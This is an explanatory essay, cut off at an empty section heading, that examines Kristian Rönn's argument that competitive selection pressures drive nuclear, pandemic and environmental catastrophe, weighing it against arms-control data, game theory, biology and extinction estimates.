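# Kristian Rönn on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse, and how they compare with AI risk

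## The argument that different catastrophes have one cause

*The Darwinian Trap* (2024), by the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, is about why people and organisations so often do things that leave everyone worse off. Rönn extends his explanation to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, environmental destruction and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have their own experts, treaties and campaigners. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first part of a three-part summary he posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Rönn traces all four to competition that rewards short-term advantage. On this view, efforts against one risk at a time do nothing about the process that keeps producing new ones.

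Rönn worked in 2013 and 2014 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied global catastrophic risks, or risks of very great harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. He later co-founded Normative, whose software calculates companies' carbon emissions, and was its chief executive according to Penguin Random House's page for *The Darwinian Trap* (2024). By the time the podcast host Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he was running Lucid Computing, which develops technology to monitor the location of export-controlled AI chips. He told Greenberg that climate had never seemed to him the most important cause, but that he chose it because governments had at least begun to coordinate on it.

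### Selection outside biology

Rönn starts from a general account of evolution. It applies to any population in which members differ from one another (variation), some differences help members last longer or multiply faster (selection), and later members inherit or copy the traits that helped (retention). A selection pressure is anything in an environment that makes some traits or strategies survive and spread more than others. For example, birds of prey catch brown mice less often than white ones, so brown fur spreads. Similarly, social media companies try out ways of holding users' attention. Infinite scrolling worked well, so rivals had to adopt it, and it is now standard.

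Mice pass on genes, and Greenberg asked what companies pass on. Rönn named strategy documents. For example, when one firm makes money from paid clicks, others copy its business model. For countries, he named laws, and said that all countries now recognise corporations as legal persons.

Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour harmful to others or the whole. The term is meant largely to stop people looking for villains. His standard biological example is cancer, in which a cell that divides without restraint outgrows its neighbours and eventually kills the body. In a December 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, he applied the idea to the American bank Wells Fargo, which tied bonuses to the number of new accounts. Staff responded by opening accounts without the customers' consent,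 and new staff under the same bonus scheme would have faced the same temptation.

Selection can also reward cooperation. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the second part of the summary, Rönn calls selection pressure that does this a Darwinian angel. Animals have defences against cancer because bodies that police their own cells outlive those that do not. He finds the same contest between selfishness and cooperation near the origin of life. Short strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, copy themselves faster than long ones, so selection favoured strands too short to encode anything useful. Longer strands probably survived because membranes sheltered them from the competition.

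Where demons win, competitors are in a multipolar trap, in which each does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Rönn illustrates this with a fishery whose quotas nobody enforces.

| | Other fleets keep to the quota | Other fleets overfish |
|---|---|---|
| **This fleet keeps to the quota** | Stocks last, for everyone | This fleet loses; the others gain for a while |
| **This fleet overfishes** | This fleet gains for a while; the others lose | Stocks collapse fast and everyone loses |

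In an invented example of the trap, a fleet earns 3 if everyone keeps to the quota, 4 if it alone overfishes, 0 if it alone holds back, and 1 if everyone overfishes. Overfishing earns a fleet more whether the others hold back (4 instead of 3) or overfish (1 instead of 0). Every fleet therefore overfishes and earns 1, though all of them could have earned 3. Economists call this result an inefficient Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone even though a better outcome exists for all. Rönn then adds an evolutionary step, in which fleets that overfish make more money, so they grow and others imitate them until no fleet that holds back remains.

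Little of this was new in 2024, and Rönn himself lists older names for it, including the tragedy of the commons, the race to the bottom and "Moloch". In legend, people sacrificed their children to the god Moloch to win wars. In another Clearer Thinking interview, the name refers to incentives that reward people for chasing a narrow goal at everyone's expense; the classic example is a military arms race. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the term a decade before Rönn's book. Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that he preferred a label that pointed to natural selection, but would now lean towards "Moloch" because having several names for the same thing is of little use.

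The claim of a common cause also has precursors. Rönn's heading "the Generator Function of Existential Risks" echoes Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose work the forum user Prljic (2019) had recommended five years earlier in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* attributes all human-made catastrophic risks to two causes: win-lose competition combined with exponentially improving technology, and man-made systems that grow fragile as they wear out the natural systems beneath them. Rönn gives only one cause. He agreed with a LessWrong reader who suggested that his contribution was to put multipolar traps at the centre, call them the root of existential risk and propose a remedy through supply chains.

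### From overfishing to extinction

The step from fisheries to the end of civilisation rests on four premises:

- Resources are limited, so one competitor's gain is often another's loss.
- Societies that extract resources faster and build stronger weapons displace those that do not.
- Selection works on present advantage. A trait that pays now will spread even if it proves ruinous many generations later.
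- No competitor can safely stop alone, because the others would carry on and win.

If all this holds, competition keeps producing heavier exploitation and deadlier weapons, and nothing in the process itself stops it before disaster. Rönn divides this competition into three races. The race for resources leads to environmental destruction, the race for power to nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and the race for intelligence to AI. The races reinforce one another. In the conversation with Rutt, survival came first among the things a society has to secure, followed by power as a means to survival and wealth as a means to power. Rutt concluded that a country might decide it was rich enough, but could hardly leave the economic race while its rivals were still arming.

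Rönn accepts that self-interest in free markets has lifted billions of people out of poverty, but argues that when resources are limited, anyone who optimises for one thing and is indifferent to another ends up working against the second. A firm that cares only about selling sponges will neglect its workers and the rivers. This is too strong as a general rule. *Moloch*, a Future of Humanity Institute post written in response to Alexander, points out that the result depends on whether success on one measure can make up for failure on another. A politician who needs both an attractive image and some real achievements cannot give up on achievements altogether. The post adds that information can correct this neglect, because customers who learn that a plantation's pesticide is making them ill will stop buying its coffee. Rönn grants a version of the point when he observes that even brutal dictatorships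 have had to look after their people a little, because they needed the labour.

The claim that the world is drifting towards catastrophe can also be disputed on economic grounds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept that faster technological progress may raise the danger in the short run. But they argue that richer societies will give up more for safety, so risk may rise for a time and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Their result can fail if policy is bad enough, and Rönn could answer that competition between states routinely produces bad policy. The disagreement is then about whether societies willing to make sacrifices for safety can achieve it when their rivals do not make the same sacrifices.

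### Evolutionary suicide and the sealed rooms

Biologists have studied evolutionary suicide, in which a population goes extinct through a trait that selection favoured in the short term. Rönn calls such traits kamikaze mutations. He first saw the effect as a teenager learning to program. He told Rutt that the predators in his simple simulations kept evolving to run faster until they had eaten all the prey and starved. The ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams found a related effect mathematically, in which prey become so cautious that they feed and breed too little and die out. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* supports the cancer example with a model of cells that give off lactic acid. Under one set of assumptions, the population grows until those cells make up about a tenth of it, and then the acid kills cells faster than they can divide.

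How often this happens in nature is much less clear. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution at the level of species and above, describes evolutionary suicide as the extreme case in a range of conflicts between what benefits the individual and what benefits the species. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that it appears in many ecological models but has received little attention from empirical researchers. Rönn gives a real example, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, which forms colonies when it starves; free riders then multiply inside the colony until it collapses. In the model in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, however, evolution generally stabilized the population, and extinction followed only under particular conditions,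 such as a strong Allee effect, where a population that falls too low cannot recover.

Rönn goes much further than any of these models. In his Fragility of Life Hypothesis, he conjectures that life shaped by natural selection tends to destroy itself, and that Earth may just have been lucky. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of new technologies as balls drawn from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones carry risks people can manage, and a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Rönn adds biological innovations to the urn. He also doubts that the draws are random, because competition may favour ever darker shades of grey.

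The obvious objection is that life has lasted some four billion years. Rönn answers with a thought experiment. Picture 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem and no knowledge of the rest. In every generation a gene for reckless consumption appears in one room in six, and everything in that room dies. (Rönn writes that a sixth of "the population" carries the gene; the sum works if that means a sixth of the rooms.) The expected number of rooms still alive after *n* generations is

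10,000,000,000 × (5/6)ⁿ

About 1.1 million rooms are left after 50 generations, about 120 after 100, and roughly one after 126. Its occupants look back on 126 generations without a disaster. If they used Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, they would put the danger at 1 in 128 per generation, when it is actually 1 in 6.

This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors alone because the failures can't be seen. The occupants would have found an unbroken record whether the danger was one in six or one in a million, because nobody would be alive in the other rooms to look. A long history of survival is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either, since the one-in-six figure is an assumption of the story. Philosophers also disagree about whether the occupants' existence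 should count in favour of the safer hypothesis, since a lower risk would leave people alive in far more rooms. The bias hides only disasters that leave no observers. Smaller ones leave traces, which is why Rönn cites past mass extinctions and nuclear near misses in support.

He also argues that if life regularly destroys itself, that would explain why nobody has found any elsewhere. Greenberg objected that an AI that wiped out its makers could still spread through the galaxy, so the absence of such AIs needs explaining too. Rönn replied that life on other planets probably died long before it could build one, perhaps when a successful predator or microbe overran a young biosphere. This answers the objection, but if life died out that early, the failure to find it is not evidence about the dangers of nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. We would also have found nothing if life on most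 planets had never got beyond microbes.

Rönn says he does not know whether the hypothesis is true. Asked on LessWrong for the best argument against it, he said that evolution may be "meta-stable". Once life is diverse enough, no single mutation is likely to kill all of it, and the standard equations for competing species suggest that the survivors would settle into a new balance. This argument offers less reassurance about humanity, which could die out even if other life recovered.

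### Evolution or game theory

Another LessWrong reader objected that evolution is not an optimisation algorithm, citing Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A second reader checked the book and found that Okasha accepts the term "optimising process" but stresses how often evolution misses the best solution. Rönn was happy to replace "algorithm" with "process", and his argument doesn't depend on the word. If anything, it needs a poor optimiser, one that takes whatever immediate improvement is available even if that leads away from the best solution.

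A reader raised a more damaging question by asking whether Rönn was using evolution only as an analogy. The reader noted that biology has other forces besides selection, that selection explains cooperation as well as conflict, and that nobody derives the business cycle from gene frequencies. Greenberg later asked much the same question, and Rönn said that the theory applies literally to companies.

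An evolutionary explanation is defensible for companies, because there are millions of them, they often fail and they copy one another. Scholars have also worked on extending evolution beyond genes. Van den Bergh's *Human Evolution beyond Biology and Culture*, for example, opens with a section on "generalised evolution". States fit much less well. There are only about two hundred, few of them disappear in any decade, and governments change their strategies on purpose. Rönn's own example of a race that nobody could leave shows the problem. The scientists at Los Alamos worked on the atomic bomb because they believed Germany was doing the same. No country with such a bomb had yet defeated one without it, so foresight drove that race rather than selection. People in this position have no assurance that the other side will stop, and ordinary game theory describes that problem well without evolution.

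Selection explains which players remain, something game theory usually takes for granted. Rönn told Rutt, from his own time as a chief executive, that a board will replace a boss who does not maximise revenue, and that investors press the board in the same way. The people left in charge are those who comply with this pressure, even if most people would rather they did not. This can happen without anyone being selfish or clever, or understanding the harm.

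Game theory leaves more room for cooperation than a single round of the fishing game suggests. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the pessimistic result depends on assuming people are wholly selfish, and that relaxing this assumption slightly lets decent behaviour prevail. Even selfish players can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each fleet keeps to the quota until another breaks it, and overfishes ever after. A fleet that breaks the quota then gets 4 once and 1 in every later season, instead of 3 every season. If a fleet values next season at *d* times this one, it does at least as well by keeping to the quota when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), that is, when *d* is at least one third. Fleets that care even moderately about next year can therefore sustain cooperation, as long as they can see who cheats. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent where one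 breach could leave nobody to retaliate.

Another LessWrong comment cited work arguing that intelligent agents that cooperate with each other can outcompete defectors, so defection may come from limited reasoning. Rönn replied that complex life needs cooperation, so observers will always find themselves where cooperation has succeeded. His reply explains why people see so much cooperation around them, but it doesn't address the claim that smarter competitors would cooperate more.

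### Selection with only one world

Greenberg suggested that natural selection could itself solve the problem. Groups that destroy themselves disappear, so over a long enough time selection should favour groups that do not. Rönn agreed that something like this led to the great advances in cooperation, from molecules to cells and from cells to bodies. But this process needs many groups, some of which survive, so it cannot work if every group dies in the same disaster.

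Biologists are wary of relying on group selection even where there are many groups. *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?* explains that selection between individuals is far stronger than selection between groups, so a cheat can spread even when it dooms the population to starve. *The Meaning of Death* allows that selection can adapt whole groups, but only in exceptional circumstances. The model closest to Rönn's worry is in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, which covers soil microbes that release enzymes to break down shared food. In a single isolated patch with a large population, microbes that invest less in enzymes always do better, and the population declines towards extinction. Small populations occasionally survive because the cheats die out by chance.

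Humanity as a whole resembles the isolated patch more than a body among other bodies. Competition between countries can still weed out policies that ruin one country at a time, and it may teach the others something, but it cannot weed out a mistake that ruins all of them at once. Rutt made a similar point about world government, which he would favour once there were at least five worlds on which to compare the results. Rönn's table of the history of life pairs each destructive adaptation with the cooperative one that overcame it. Cancer is paired with the body's defences against it, and tribal conflict with language and law. The last row, for nations, lists the global arms race as the destructive adaptation and has a question mark in place of the cooperative one.

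## Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics as a race for power

No higher authority can punish a government the way a government can fine a fishing fleet for breaking its quota. Rönn said on The Jim Rutt Show that a ban without enforcement is basically useless, and that the world came closest to having a police force when the United States had no equal. Without such a force, each state has to arm itself or risk losing out to those that do. Keen On America, another podcast that interviewed Rönn, connects his argument with "offensive realism", the theory that states seek as much power as they can get because they cannot be sure what their rivals intend.

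### From stone axes to nuclear bombs

Rönn argues that this rivalry has steadily raised the number of people a weapon can kill. He writes that a stone axe could kill one person in a minute, while nuclear bombs could kill billions. He told Rutt that the book plots the deadliest weapons of each age, including swords, bows, gunboats and Gatling guns, by how many people they could kill, and that the curve is exponential. If the trend holds, we should expect weapons that can more or less end the world.

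The curve starts with a single weapon, an axe that kills one person, but the billions of deaths at its other end would require a large part of the world's nuclear arsenal. Most of those deaths would also not happen within the minute, because in the projection Rönn relies on, most victims starve over the following two years. Comparing one axe with one bomb would still give a huge increase, though a smaller one.

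The power of individual bombs also stopped growing after 1961, when the Soviet Union tested the largest, with a force of about 50 million tonnes of TNT. Both superpowers then turned to smaller warheads that missiles could deliver accurately, because extra explosive power had little military use. Competition favoured weapons that helped a country win or deter a war, and beyond a certain point those were not the deadliest ones.

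The number of warheads has also fallen. It peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it was about 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a yearbook summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia made nearly all of this 83% cut without being compelled to. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, although officials often credit more recent agreements.

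This decline counts against the view that no state can risk holding back, but it does not refute it, because the two countries kept enough weapons to destroy each other. The decline may be ending. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest are waiting to be dismantled. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the usable total roughly 130 higher than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too, because dismantlement is slowing while countries deploy new weapons faster. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and France's president ordered an increase in March 2026.

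The treaties are weakening at the same time. New START, which DW describes as the last international agreement limiting the number of nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. President Trump wants a three-way treaty with Russia and China, but China is resisting. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) cites China's smaller arsenal as one consideration. A cap at present levels would leave China with about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States.

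Talks of some kind may still follow. After the three countries' leaders met in November, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). The next month, the Arms Control Association published a report with a more hopeful headline, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Both reports can be right, because countries can reduce the risk of accidental war, for example with hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, without giving up any warheads.

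### The race against Germany

Rönn writes that fear of a German bomb made "inaction untenable" in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. This is hard to dispute for the early years, because many of the physicists were refugees from Hitler who knew how good German nuclear physics was.

But they were wrong about the race. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. After learning that Germany had given up, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

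Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Rönn could reply that the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival, which may be true for Groves. But if the theory allows any present or future rival, it can explain every weapons project and no evidence could count against it. Rotblat's account suggests more narrowly that fear of a rival can start a project, which curiosity, careers and a different war can then keep going. It also shows how much a race depends on information about the rival, since the Allies spent more than two years racing an opponent that had largely stopped competing.

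### A small risk taken every year

Once rivals have the weapons, they also risk using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Rönn told Rutt that Petrov probably prevented a third world war. But Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

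Rönn also counts weapons that people have lost, stolen, accidentally detonated or nearly released. A bomb lost at sea is dangerous, but unlike a false alarm, it does not make one country think that another is attacking. The arms race matters most when there is a false alarm. According to SIPRI, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. Countries keep them ready partly because they fear losing them in a surprise attack, and this readiness leaves less time to find out that an alarm is false.

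Rutt compared the situation to rolling dice over and over. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rutt worked out the 87% before the interview. Rönn, using the same 2%, said 80%, which is slightly too low.

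The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Both assumptions are questionable. If the risk began at 2% and then fell each year by a twentieth of its current level, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about one in three. A crisis can raise the risk for years, while a narrow escape may frighten leaders into lowering it.

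The chance of war over a century also depends on how uncertain the annual rate is. Suppose the true rate is either 0.1% or 3.9% a year, with equal probability. The average is 2%, but the chance of war within a century is 54%, because in half of the cases the world stays fairly safe. Repeated risks do add up, as Rutt says, but an average annual rate isn't enough to work out how fast.

Rönn considers 2% a year not unreasonable. He told Rutt that his friend Seth Baum had modelled the danger from known incidents and arrived at about 1%, and that governments have probably kept other incidents secret. Such a calculation also requires judging how likely each incident was to end in war, and Petrov's case shows how hard that is. The absence of nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, doesn't settle which figure is right. The chance of getting through those 77 years without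 a nuclear war is about 46% at a risk of 1% a year and 21% at 2%.

### Five billion deaths and extinction

These probabilities cover any nuclear war, whether it involves a few warheads or thousands. For the worst case, Rönn cites a 2022 study that projected 5 billion deaths from a large war between Russia and the United States. He places it in *Nature*, but Lili Xia and colleagues published it in the related journal *Nature Food*. They used climate models to estimate how much sunlight soot from burning cities would block, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would remain. In their largest scenario, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere, and more than 5 billion people starve within about two years. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

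The result depends on how much soot the fires would send high enough into the atmosphere to stay there, which scientists dispute, and on how well people would adapt. The study projects mass death rather than extinction, with about 3 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people left alive. Rönn writes in one place that such a war could send humanity back to the Stone Age, and in another that nuclear weapons could kill "most, if not all" human and animal life. For humans, the study supports "most" but not "all".

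A nuclear war could still be an existential risk if the survivors never recovered. Their recovery would depend on whether they could keep farming, relearn lost skills and avoid further wars, and it cannot be predicted from the number of deaths.

### Engineered pathogens and the cheated ban

Rönn told Rutt that engineered diseases could do far more harm than nuclear weapons. Covid was less deadly than people first feared but still brought whole societies to a halt, and earlier pandemics killed millions without anyone designing them. He expects officials in Washington or Beijing to repeat the Los Alamos argument that they had better develop such a weapon before the other side does.

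Other support for the comparison comes from Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that even at the height of the Cold War, a nuclear exchange aimed at cities would not have seriously threatened most countries in the southern hemisphere, whereas a severe enough pandemic would threaten every unprepared country. Their claim about the south looks optimistic given the famine study, since soot would spread far beyond the countries at war. But a pandemic spreads from person to person, and medicine may be too slow to stop it. Covid vaccines took 586 days to develop and deliver to a billion people, while the Omicron variant infected nearly half of Europe in 100 days.

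In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the US stocks destroyed, without a treaty or a promise from Moscow. If these weapons are so powerful, his decision contradicts the race model, which predicts that no major state would give them up while its rival might keep them. Nixon's advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons would also be cheap, so American work on them could have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Giving them up was therefore in America's interest, and the country was not in a multipolar trap.

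The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. *When biology becomes a threat to us all*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that it banned an entire category of weapons of mass destruction during the Cold War. But the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

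Rutt brought up this cheating, and it is good evidence for Rönn's view that bans need enforcement. It is much weaker evidence for selection, because under selection the country that cheated should have gained on the one that kept its word. The Soviet Union gained nothing visible from the weapons before it collapsed, and it could not use them to deter anyone because they were secret.

Rutt proposed radical openness as a remedy for cheating. Every state would let anyone visit and photograph any place that is not private, and the others would cut off all trade with any state that refused. Rönn loved the idea but doubted that it would last, because states would be tempted over time to take it less seriously in the name of national security.

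### People who are not in the race

Gopal and colleagues think a pandemic severe enough to cause global collapse is more likely to come from an accident in a state weapons programme, or from a deliberate attack by a terrorist group or individual, than from nature. Rönn's theory covers weapons programme accidents reasonably well. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident, but the Soviet Union had the anthrax there only because it was trying to get ahead of its rivals. Accidents in ordinary medical research are less closely connected to any contest for power.

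The theory is least useful for explaining an attacker who acts alone. Rutt suggested that people might soon be able to make a dangerous pathogen at home, and Rönn agreed that technologies within reach of individuals are harder to govern. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible is not trying to outcompete anyone, and would not stop if every government disarmed. Competition may help explain why the necessary tools become cheap and widespread, but not why someone would use them for mass killing.

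Gopal and colleagues recommend better protective equipment for workers who maintain food, water and power supplies, and monitoring that would detect a new disease early. A country that adopts these measures is safer even if its rivals do nothing, so they do not depend on solving the problem of trust between states. Rönn's emphasis on global coordination can make them easy to overlook.

### What makes an arms race stop

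Rönn treats competition for limited resources as enough to keep weapons growing, but the biologist Douglas Emlen, who studies horns, tusks and antlers, found that it is not enough in animals. Nearly all animals compete, but few grow enormous weapons. In *Animal Weapons* (2014), Emlen argues that an arms race also requires a valuable resource that one animal can defend, and one-on-one fights. Dung beetle species that guard tunnels, where a rival has to meet them head on, often have huge horns, unlike species that fight over balls of dung in the open, where many rivals scramble at once.

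Emlen finds the same pattern in human warfare. Ancient Mediterranean warships grew rapidly after the invention of the ram, which turned sea battles into duels between ships. The Cold War, a contest between two superpowers, met all the necessary conditions for an arms race. He argues that a race ends when one of the conditions disappears, when larger weapons cost more than they bring in, or when someone finds a cheap way to counter them, such as using submarines against battleships.

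This fits the nuclear figures better than an ever-rising curve does. The Soviet Union spent more than it could afford, its race with the United States ended when it collapsed, and the deepest cuts followed. It is less clear what to expect now that China is catching up, but a three-way rivalry may produce several two-way races. SIPRI reports that advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States want larger deployments in response to China, and that India is developing missiles that can reach China while still planning for war with Pakistan.

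Fear can also stop, or at least interrupt, a race. Rönn told Clearer Thinking that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers so close to war that they had to cooperate. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States agreed to withdraw its own from Turkey. They did this without a world government, though the number of warheads kept rising for another 24 years.

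Biological weapons hardly meet Emlen's conditions. A pathogen cannot hold territory, and having more of it does not win a duel, which may be why the United States could give up such weapons in 1969. But Emlen's account explains why weapons can be dangerous even without a race. Large horns prevent most fights because they take so many resources to grow that a weak animal cannot fake them, so rivals can see who would win. Nuclear warheads became smaller and cheaper during the Cold War, which put them within reach of more countries, and a biological weapon can be both cheap and secret. Rivals then cannot reliably judge one another's strength, and an attacker who does not expect to survive has no reason to care who is stronger.

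## Environmental collapse as a race for resources

In Rönn's race for resources, environmental damage is a by-product of getting something else, such as food, timber or electricity, whereas countries build nuclear weapons to threaten people. This makes the damage easier to stop than an arms race in one respect, because a cleaner way of getting the same thing would satisfy everyone. But the damage is also harder to undo, because much of it remains after the activity stops.

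### Why restraint loses

Rönn writes that felling a tree took days with a stone axe and takes seconds with a modern harvester. (Days is an overestimate, since Danish researchers using real Stone Age axes in the 1950s felled oaks a foot thick in half an hour.) A society that clears its forests faster can feed more people and equip a larger army, and can then take land from neighbours who left their forests standing. The neighbours have to copy it or lose their land, so societies that preserve their forests disappear over time.

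His book opens with Picher, an Oklahoma mining town that grew rich on lead and zinc early in the twentieth century. The mines left heaps of toxic waste where children played, and Picher is now a ghost town. Rönn stressed on The Jim Rutt Show that the mining executives were after profit and meant no harm. Picher also shows how the race for resources feeds the race for power, because its district supplied more than half the lead and zinc the United States used in the First World War.

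But people can also exhaust a resource without any rival. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner could profit from hunting whales to extinction if the whales bred slowly enough. The same logic applies to a forest that is worth $100 million as timber but yields $2 million a year if the owner harvests only the new growth. An owner who fells all of it and invests the money at 5% earns $5 million a year. Rönn could answer that competition between investors helps to set the 5%, but an impatient owner would fell the forest even without that competition.

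Rönn's main real-world example of overfishing, the Grand Banks cod off Newfoundland, also only partly fits his theory. As it predicts, foreign fleets caught enormous amounts there in the 1960s. But Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and set quotas, and the cod had still collapsed by 1992, largely because government scientists had overestimated how many there were. Rönn told Rutt that European Union rules have given the overfished Baltic Sea a chance to recover. The EU banned most fishing for eastern Baltic cod in 2019, but the cod had shown little sign of recovery by 2025. Ministers had often set quotas higher than scientists advised, so a central authority can end the race between fleets and still allow too much fishing.

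### Damage that adds up

Countries can dismantle warheads, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted. The UN Environment Programme estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If annual emissions fell by 83%, as the number of warheads has since 1986, five years would still add about 34 billion tonnes, and temperatures would keep rising, though more slowly.

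Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. This looks like Rönn's trap, because some countries' cuts did not stop others from emitting more. However, his theory also predicts that countries that hold back will fall behind, and Britain has not obviously fallen behind. It has roughly halved the emissions from its own territory since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than two thirds. Some of the cut came from importing goods that Britain used to make, but its emissions including those from imports have also fallen.

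### Earlier organisms that changed the planet

Other organisms altered the atmosphere with their waste before humans did. Rönn draws on the palaeontologist Peter Ward to list six catastrophes that living things may have caused or made worse. Geologists accept some of these explanations much more widely than others.

| Event | Rönn's biological cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 billion years ago | Cyanobacteria released oxygen, which poisoned other organisms | Geologists agree on the source of the oxygen. The mass death is an inference, because microbes leave few fossils. |
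| Snowball Earth glaciations, 720–635 million years ago | Complex algae used up carbon dioxide and cooled the planet | The cause is disputed. Chemical traces suggest that algae became abundant only after the first glaciation. |
| Late Ordovician extinction, 445 million years ago | Early land plants broke down rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air | Most researchers accept that the climate cooled. The role of plants is one hypothesis among several. |
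| Late Devonian extinction, 375–360 million years ago | Larger plants sent nutrients into the sea, and the resulting algae used up the oxygen | This is a leading explanation for the loss of oxygen, with volcanic eruptions as its main rival. |
| Permian–Triassic extinction, 252 million years ago | Methane-producing microbes multiplied after eruptions | Most geologists blame the eruptions, in Siberia. The microbes are a minority view. |
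| Triassic–Jurassic extinction, 201 million years ago | Bacteria gave off toxic hydrogen sulfide after eruptions | Most geologists blame the eruptions. The gas was present in some seas and may have added to the deaths. |

Rönn told Clearer Thinking that algae or bacteria arguably caused four out of six past mass extinctions. That matches his table, in which he attributes the other two to land plants, but he compiled the table to illustrate destruction by living things. Palaeontologists usually count five great extinctions since animals became common. Rönn includes four of them, but not the one that killed the dinosaurs after an asteroid struck.

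The Great Oxidation Event is good evidence that one successful kind of organism can transform the whole planet. It is not a case of evolutionary suicide, because the cyanobacteria that caused it are still abundant. Their oxygen also made large animals possible.

### How many species are at risk

Rönn writes that nearly half of all species are at risk of extinction within our lifetime. The figure in the main international assessment is much lower. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, estimated that about 1 million of the world's 8 million animal and plant species, or about one in eight, face extinction, many of them within decades. This assumes that 10% of the 5.5 million insect species are at risk, along with about 25% of other species.

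The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature gives a higher proportion. In October 2025 it classed 28% of the species it covered as threatened (48,646 of 172,620). These species are not a random sample, because biologists know far more about mammals and birds than about beetles. The proportion is close to half in some groups, including amphibians (41%) and reef-building corals (44%). Catherine Finn and colleagues reported in 2023 that 48% of about 70,000 animal species had declining populations, but a declining species may still be far from extinction.

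Rönn told Rutt that climate change in particular was to blame for a possible 50% loss. The biologist Mark Urban reviewed 485 studies in 2024 and estimated that climate change would put about 5% of species at risk at 2.7°C of warming, and about 30% at 5.4°C. IPBES ranks changes in land and sea use, and direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, above climate change as causes of the decline in nature. This ranking fits the idea of a race for resources fairly well, though the total is much smaller than Rönn's.

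### What countries have agreed about fossil fuels

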